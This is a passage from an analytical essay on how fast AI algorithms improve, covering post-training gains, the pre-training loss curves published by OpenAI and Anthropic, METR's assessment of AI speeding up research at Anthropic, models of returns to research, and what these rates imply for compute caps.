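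A test that holds compute fixed would give better evidence. A developer could take one pre-trained model and apply the best post-training methods of successive years to it, with the same compute for training and answering each time. Continued large gains would suggest that the faster rate will last. If the gains shrank once reinforcement learning stopped taking a growing share of compute, the steep climb came mostly from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. Faster progress on tasks that programs can't easily check would also be evidence of a lasting change.

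### Reinforcement learning may itself depend on scale

Gains from reinforcement learning seem to grow with the compute already spent on pre-training. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and at the highest amounts of reinforcement learning, pre-training loss predicted the ranking of the models almost perfectly. Models that had seen more pre-training data also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text.

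For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning also changed, rising from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a poorly pre-trained model, gave worse results for the same total compute.

Khatri and colleagues found that scale also affects which methods are best. In experiments that took over 400,000 GPU hours, scores rose along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and some methods that led at small scale had lower ceilings than the alternatives. A larger model reached a higher ceiling than a smaller one, and using more precise arithmetic in a model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. When ceilings differ, the compute-equivalent gain grows without limit, because no amount of compute would take the inferior method to 61%.

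In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. This evidence is only suggestive, since the chess models are tiny and Khatri and colleagues worked mainly with one model of 8 billion parameters. But if the pattern holds for frontier models, some of the recent gain from post-training came from earlier growth in pre-training, and slower growth in pre-training would eventually reduce the gains from post-training too. Developers can still make large gains for a time without a larger total training run, as they did with GPT-5.

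### Why nobody has a good rate for post-training

Estimating a yearly rate requires several gains measured the same way at different dates, along with the compute used for each. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek is a partial exception. According to Khatri and colleagues, it used 100,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Epoch AI could only assume that the extra post-training took between 1% and 100% as much compute as the original model.

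The best-known rate for post-training improvements is 3 times a year, from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Anthropic multiplied growth in training compute of 4.2 times a year by 2.8 for algorithms, the figure from the 2024 study, and by 3 for post-training, which gave growth in effective compute of about 35 times a year. It called the 3 an "informal estimate", gave no reasoning for it, and acknowledged in the same document that it did not yet have a metric for such improvements.

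The guess raised one of Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous acceleration, which the company set at two years of average progress within a single year, or about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute. Without the factor of 3, the same rule would have given about 140-fold. The guess matches the popular rate for pre-training only by coincidence, and neither figure supports the other.

Benchmark scores may also exaggerate progress, especially for models trained with reinforcement learning, because developers train them on the same kind of checkable task that most benchmarks contain. Ho thinks this should lower estimates of progress only slightly, since models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks, but he doesn't know how to make the correction precise.

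### When these gains may be added to the 0.5 figure

A forecaster may add post-training gains to the 2024 rate, but only in part, or not at all, to rates based on benchmarks.

| Starting point | Post-training already included | What a forecaster may add |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, from pre-training loss | none | gains made after the starting model |
| *Rosetta Stone*, Whitfill and colleagues, MIRI | some | only whatever part is missing |
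| Trend in the ECI | all that benchmarks capture | nothing |

A forecast should add a one-off gain only if its starting model doesn't already include it. A forecast made in 2024 from GPT-4o could reasonably add one order of magnitude for the arrival of reasoning models. One that starts from a current reasoning model should add nothing for that step, and needs separate evidence that further steps are coming.

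A forecaster who treats longer thinking as a separate source of progress should also leave it out of the post-training gain. On Ho and Berg's split, this lowers that gain from a factor of 10 to about 3. Similarly, if the forecast for training compute includes reinforcement learning, gains from using more of it belong to compute, not algorithms. OpenAI, for example, used ten times more of it for o3 than for o1.

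The boundary between the two stages is also becoming less clear. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, so some of the benefit of reinforcement learning reached V3 as better training data. If a study of V3 counts this benefit as progress in data and a study of the reasoning model counts it as progress in post-training, adding the two results would count it twice.

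## What the laboratories' own loss curves show

Leading laboratories rarely publish their pre-training losses, so outsiders could not easily check whether the trend that Ho and colleagues measured had continued after 2023. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Both curves show pre-training improving faster in 2026 than before, clearly at OpenAI and less clearly at Anthropic. Neither company has published how much compute each model used, so the curves can't be used to calculate a new rate of algorithmic progress.

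### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pachocki reported the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's internal source code that the models had not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, defines loss as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists the main values and the capabilities that Pachocki associates with them:

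| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capabilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | unknown |

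Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR now gives a range of 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the newer pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 in about five or six months, compared with about three years at the older pace.

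The older pace is an average over a very uneven period. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period up to early 2026. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss then hardly changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. The steady fall began with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models became much more capable during the flat years, but mostly through post-training and reasoning.

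### Possible errors in the measurement

The flat years may partly reflect a change of tokenizer. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's loss averages 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its average rises to 1.01. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the later break look sharper. It would not explain the fall since GPT-5.3 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

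Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself describes the set of test text as small. A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all.

A change in the training data is harder to rule out. If OpenAI began to train its models on more code, their loss on code would fall even if they predicted other kinds of text no better. Raschka cites adjusting the share of code in the training text as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pre-training. Such a change would count as algorithmic progress under the usual definition, which includes better data, but a test on code alone would exaggerate the progress.

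### Why a loss curve does not give a rate

As with the 2024 study's data, a researcher can calculate the rate of algorithmic progress from a fall in loss only if they also know the slope of the scaling law and the growth in training compute. In an invented example, a laboratory's loss falls by 0.15 in a year.

| Fall in loss from ten times more compute | Growth in effective compute | Algorithmic gain if training compute grew 3.2-fold | Algorithmic gain if training compute grew 32-fold |
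|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 OOMs | 320-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.075 | 2.0 OOMs | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.10 | 1.5 OOMs | 10-fold | none |

The same fall in loss could mean that algorithms improved 320-fold or not at all. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the training compute of its 13 models, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Outsiders would still need to know how steeply loss falls as compute increases. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train models of several sizes with one recipe and test them on the same code.

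The slope also changes as loss approaches its minimum, E, and nobody knows what the minimum is for this code. Pachocki acknowledges this, according to Cornelißen. Between GPT-4 and the newer model in the first table, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76. If reducible loss (loss minus E) falls as effective compute to the power −0.05, roughly the exponent that Ho and colleagues found, this drop required 1.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute with a minimum of zero, and 4.0 with a minimum of 0.5. The usual forecast of half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms gives about 3.7 over this period. So depending on the minimum, OpenAI's data could mean that progress was less than half as fast as forecasters assumed or slightly faster than they assumed.

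The comparison between the two periods also depends on the minimum loss, which is unknown. If the minimum is 0.5, lowering loss by 0.01 takes about 1.6 times as many orders of magnitude of compute at a loss of 0.76 as at 0.91. The growth of effective compute would then have changed by more than the slope of the loss curve, which changed sevenfold.

Algorithms may have kept improving during the flat years. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and it may have made other models of that period small to make them cheap to run. If a model from 2025 matched GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, the curve would be flat even though algorithms had improved tenfold. Part of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from a return to larger training runs.

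### A backlog released at once

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) thinks the break has a fairly ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips grew. It solved the problem in early 2026 and could then use everything it had accumulated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break.

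In this account, OpenAI used its spare chips after Spud's training for several training runs, each larger than the last. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was enough time. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

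If this account is right, the average over both periods would be a better guide to the future than either of METR's two slopes. The first slope is too low because OpenAI was not yet using its improvements, and the second is too high because OpenAI then used them all within a few months. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year, a quarter of the recent pace.

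The account fits the long flat stretch well, and Brockman's description supports it. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow during 2027, once OpenAI has used up its backlog of old research and spare chips. If loss keeps falling by about 0.15 a year, something else must be driving it. The fall had not stopped by November 2026, since the unreleased model that METR left out of its fit has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

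Pachocki thinks progress could become even faster. After OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he thinks a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. That would be a reason to expect the fall to continue after the backlog is gone, but the published losses can't confirm his forecast.

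### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses are a partial test of the backlog account, because they kept falling while OpenAI's were flat. The curve that Kaplan published starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the company's internal measure of capability.

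METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's article appeared. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be clearer at OpenAI partly because its loss had been so flat before. The two companies test their models on different text, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, not the values. Even the shapes depend on how close each company's models are to the lowest possible loss on its own text.

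If a backlog at OpenAI were the whole explanation, Anthropic's curve should have no break in 2026. A weaker break suggests that the backlog explains part of OpenAI's acceleration and something common to both companies explains the rest. Larger clusters of chips, better training data and AI systems that help with research are all possible causes. There is some evidence against larger clusters as the cause at Anthropic. In its October assessment, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration in capability (quoted in dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). But that assessment concerned capability scores, which can rise for reasons unrelated to pre-training.

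### Why capability indices show no break in early 2026

A sharp improvement in pre-training should make the finished models improve faster too. OpenAI's loss began to fall in early 2026, yet METR found no break at that time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which it used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Capabilities are still improving faster than they once did. According to Cornelißen, METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months between 2019 and 2025.

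In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Either ability can raise benchmark scores, and both indices let models write long answers. OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities to different degrees over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and notes of this type get less review than its research reports.

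A break in one source of progress could be invisible in an index that combines several. Suppose, as an invented example, an index rises by 14 points in 2025, with 12 coming from better use of long answers and 2 from better pre-training. In 2026 it rises by another 14 points, with 6 coming from long answers and 8 from pre-training. The contribution from pre-training has quadrupled, but the index still follows a straight line.

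This requires gains from long answers to slow at about the same time as pre-training speeds up. That would be a coincidence unless the two are connected, perhaps because OpenAI moved researchers and chips from one to the other. METR's explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence that OpenAI made such a shift.

There is better evidence that capability can rise without a fall in loss. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought Anthropic large gains on measures such as the ECI but almost no change in loss. The timing at OpenAI also fits, because its capability began improving faster more than a year before the break in its loss. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) separates the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025,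 and nostalgebraist suspects that the cause was the same kind of training, adopted later.

Alternatively, the indices may be poor at detecting acceleration. dprkay suggests that they may tend to produce straight lines, because benchmark designers respond to the latest models and developers respond to the latest benchmarks. If so, the missing break is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI's models improved faster in 2026.

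### Progress with training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan said that algorithms dominated recent progress and that most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These statements bear more directly on whether larger training runs explain algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some models used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A comment by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the 10²⁶ figure covers post-training as well as pre-training.

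Meta used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If the largest training runs had kept growing by half an order of magnitude a year, they would have reached about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a third of that, and some still advanced the frontier.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the scale-dependence argument, in which measured progress stops when training runs stop growing. Scale-dependent gains from old inventions can't explain why a new model beats an older one that used as much compute or more. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction may still be right about the years up to 2023, but a forecaster should not assume that the same mechanism produced most of the progress since.

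The disclosure covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that this leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The steepest recent improvement could therefore still have needed larger training runs. Anthropic also gave one upper limit instead of a figure for each model, so nobody can calculate a rate of algorithmic progress from its compute and loss curve.

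Distillation may also make the smaller models look more efficient than they are. dprkay suspects that recent Opus models improved quickly partly because Anthropic could distil from Mythos. The limit may not include the compute that went into Mythos.

The disclosure could also change the benchmark-based estimates. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. If databases do the same, the estimated rate of progress will be too low only if the overstatement has grown over time, because a constant factor cancels out. For example, if a database is right about a model from 2024 but lists three times the true compute for an equally capable model from 2026, the estimated gain over the two years will be too low by a factor of 3, or about 1.7 a year. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he doesn't have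 their data. If he is right, its recent models partly reflect a lead over other laboratories, and the field as a whole has improved more slowly.

Anthropic is not short of compute, even if its training runs are small. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so one quarter's spending would pay for about 70 of them. Much of the money goes on running models for customers, but some pays for the experiments researchers use to find better methods. Algorithmic progress could therefore still depend on a growing supply of compute, even if models no longer need larger training runs.

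## Researchers, experiments and AI labour behind the rate

Better methods come from researchers who think of ideas and chips to test them on. Laboratories added both quickly while the trend held. If the trend depended on that growth, projecting half an order of magnitude a year means assuming that both will keep growing at the old pace, or that AI systems will do enough of the research to make up the difference.

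### The standard model of research effort

The usual model relates efficiency to all the research that anyone has done so far:

efficiency = c · (cumulative research effort)ʳ

Here c is a constant and r measures the returns to research. Doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, as Ho explains in Epoch AI's newsletter, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. When yearly effort grows by the same factor g for a long time, cumulative effort is also multiplied by g each year, and efficiency is multiplied by gʳ.

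For efficiency to triple each year, annual effort must triple if r = 1, grow 1.7-fold if r = 2, and grow ninefold if r = 0.5. A laboratory with a constant staff and stock of chips would still make progress, but each year's work would add a smaller share to the total.

The following table assumes r = 1 and a long period in which effort tripled every year. It shows the yearly gain in efficiency if the growth of effort then changes.

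| Growth in effort from now on | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 81 |
| 2 times a year | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 1.5 times a year | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 9 |
| No growth | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

With no growth in effort, four years bring about as much progress as 14 months did before.

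The relative size of the slowdown doesn't depend on r. If the growth of effort, measured in orders of magnitude, halves, the rate of progress eventually halves too, because r multiplies the growth of effort both before and after the change. To project the rate, a forecaster mainly needs to know how fast effort has grown and will grow. The value of r matters most when AI systems do the research, because progress then increases the supply of effort.

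Effort itself combines labour and experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested this formula:

research effort = labour^0.55 · experiment compute^0.45

Ten times as many equally good researchers with the same chips would then produce only about 3.5 times as much. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, puts compute growth at threefold a year and uses the formula to estimate that this alone raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year.

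### What past progress implies about r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the logarithm of yearly progress by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. A higher estimate of past progress therefore gives a higher r, unless the estimate of growth in effort rises too.

Suppose, as an invented example, that research labour grew 1.5-fold a year while compute tripled. By Greenblatt's formula, effort grew about 2.05-fold a year.

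| Yearly progress due to research | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 3.2 |

Many published estimates of r use the threefold rate from the 2024 study. Ho expects replacing it with his own guess of tenfold to raise r several-fold, but in this formula the change roughly doubles r. He also isn't sure how fast progress was before the recent growth in post-training, and dividing a recent rate by the growth of effort in earlier years would be a mistake.

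Scale-dependent gains lower the estimate, because research effort didn't produce any progress that came from running old inventions at larger scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant, which would halve r. Halving a threefold rate on a logarithmic scale gives the 1.7 in the table's first row. Davidson, as described earlier, thinks this correction is small for companies that measure gains against their own recent methods.

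The two corrections matter because of a threshold at r = 1. If r is above 1 and AI systems do all the research, each gain in efficiency allows enough extra AI research to produce the next gain sooner, so progress keeps speeding up without more chips. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In the invented example, a threefold rate puts r at 1.5, and the correction for scale dependence lowers it to below 1.

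The threshold is also higher if experiments need chips. With a fixed supply of chips, effort grows only as AI labour to the power of 0.55, so r would have to exceed about 1.8. After considering both corrections, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before, though still possible.

### How fast the inputs have grown

Chips are the better documented of the two inputs. Anthropic's spending on chips is growing fast, but it is only a loose guide to how much compute researchers get, because it also covers serving customers.

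Revenue has helped to finance this growth. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Growth accelerated because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, was becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing at that pace once it earns most of the revenue.

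The supply of chips sets another limit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a growing share of it. Once they hold a much larger share, perhaps within a few years, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production. Companies were already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

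In the invented example, where labour grows 1.5-fold a year and progress had been threefold, slower growth in compute would eventually have the following effects.

| Growth in experiment compute | Growth in research effort | Progress per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.05 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 times a year | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| None | 1.25 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

Laboratories publish less about research labour. They can't easily triple their research staff every year by hiring, but AI systems can add labour much faster. The best evidence on how much labour AI adds comes from Anthropic.

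### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

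The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers unreleased models as well as public ones. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

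When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

An index that rises twice as fast implies that the rate of algorithmic progress more than doubled, because METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster. For example, if compute and algorithms had each contributed half an order of magnitude a year, and the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, algorithms would now have to contribute at least one and a half orders of magnitude a year, three times their earlier rate.

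| Speed-up in the index | Growth in effective compute | Remainder due to algorithms | Algorithmic factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs | 3.2 |
| 1.1 times | 1.1 OOMs | 0.6 OOMs | 4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.4 OOMs | 0.9 OOMs | 8 |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs | 25 |

The range is wide, and the higher figures probably overstate gains in training efficiency, because models also score better when they use more computation per answer. But even a 1.4-fold speed-up in the index would mean that Anthropic's recent progress has been faster than half an order of magnitude a year.

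METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but judged that other factors probably played a large role when it began in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence on whether the old rate still holds.

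### Disagreements about the cause

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. If AI triples the researchers' output and Anthropic triples their experiment compute, then by Greenblatt's formula the extra labour multiplies research effort by 1.8 and the extra chips multiply it by 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of that increase. If the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI includes the effects of both the labour and the chips, AI's share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

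METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments could still have grown faster. Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, though, and chips are scarce. If experiment compute rose only half as much as labour on a logarithmic scale, AI's share would be 57%. METR could also reasonably credit AI with chips that were worth buying only because AI had made the researchers faster. The argument matters for forecasting however the credit is divided, because under this model a shortage of chips would reduce the acceleration even if AI systems kept improving.

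A different objection comes from nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic got the same speed-up from reasoning training as OpenAI, only later. Nobody credited OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it. On this view, each company sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic took the lead when its speed-up came. The frontier as a whole has not sped up twice, to four times its original pace.

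Late adoption of reasoning training explains why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, whose acceleration came before the October 2025 break. It also fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. It explains 2026 less well, because Anthropic's pre-training loss also seems to have fallen faster that year, and reinforcement learning barely changes that loss. Late adoption probably explains a good part of the break in the index, but it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then.

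The size of the newest models is another possible cause of the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, cites leaked information as a sign that the model belonged to a new and larger tier. If the model's training compute was above Anthropic's trend, progress could slow again once compute returned to the trend. METR had access to Anthropic's compute data and rejected this explanation for the acceleration as a whole.

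### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, it must have raised the output of researchers by much more. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Research also depends on experiments, and if they matter about as much as labour, labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold.

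Cotra's last step is to account for ideas getting harder to find, which means that a one-time increase in research labour speeds up progress only for a while. In the earlier example, with r = 1 and effort that triples each year, suppose AI doubles the amount of research from next year onward and then gets no better. Efficiency would grow fivefold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third, almost back to the old rate. Progress stays faster only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers at Anthropic now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

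Employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier experiments give a reason for caution. Kwa recalls that open-source developers in a 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

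Estimates based on output from earlier in 2026 are much lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helped with nothing else. Under those assumptions, producing eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

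His result hardly changed when he varied his assumption about whether code can substitute for other research work. It depends more on how verbose AI-written code is. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, his more detailed model gives a gain of about 2, compared with his central estimate of 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions. By Greenblatt's formula, a gain of 2.5 makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a gain of 3.5.

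Greenblatt was more sceptical. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast at everything they do.

These figures fit Cotra's tenfold estimate only if AI's help grew several-fold within a few months. There is one small experiment on how quickly that help grows. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain between two models, but it comes from a pilot with a single, well-defined task. Cotra's tenfold estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because it assumes that there was a twofold acceleration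 and that AI caused nearly all of it, and both assumptions are in doubt.

### Reasons to expect a faster or slower rate

Cotra expects the acceleration to build on itself, because better models help researchers produce the next ones sooner. A simple extrapolation of this process would lead to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and sees no clear bottleneck. He points out that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so experts outside the companies had underestimated the pace.

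Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though the details of its analysis are redacted. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. So far the gain comes mostly from AI helping people, who still choose the experiments.

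Ho expects experiment compute to be a strong limit. He quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a shortage of chips already holds some companies back. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and having less compute makes it harder to run experiments.

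Research is also hard to divide among AI agents. Cotra notes that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person, so she measures AI's help as an increase in each researcher's speed. If each step of a project depends on the result of the one before, thousands of AI agents working in parallel won't speed it up in proportion to their number.

Forethought considers whether AI could run short of good data and ideas to learn from. Much of the recent improvement in data came from collecting what human experts already know, and to get beyond the level of the best experts, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves. They also learn today's methods from millions of human-written explanations, which wouldn't exist for a method newly invented by AI, so they may be worse at using it. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not to prevent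 it from accelerating, since each new step would face roughly the same handicap. It suggests that every step might take 50% longer, which would reduce a rate of 3x a year to about 2.1x.

These views differ mostly on what happens when AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips, and no laboratory has yet been in that position. Anthropic's acceleration happened while its compute was also growing quickly. Ho leans against an explosive acceleration because compute is limited, but still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

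## What different rates do to forecasts and compute limits

An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress compounds every year. It matters most for a rule that holds training compute at a fixed level, because new models can then improve only through better algorithms. In a forecast where compute also grows, the same error is smaller relative to the total projected progress.

### What a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after five years

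Suppose a law bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, after t years a run at the cap will perform as well as a run of 10²⁴ · rᵗ FLOP that uses the methods from when the law took effect (the reference algorithm).

| Rate per year | Where the rate comes from | Worth of the cap after five years (FLOP) | Years until it is worth 10²⁶ FLOP |
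|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | small models trained at fixed compute, 2019–2025 | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 3 | the 2024 study of pre-training | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 |
| 6 | the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 |
| 10 | Ho's guess for all training | 10²⁹ | 2.0 |

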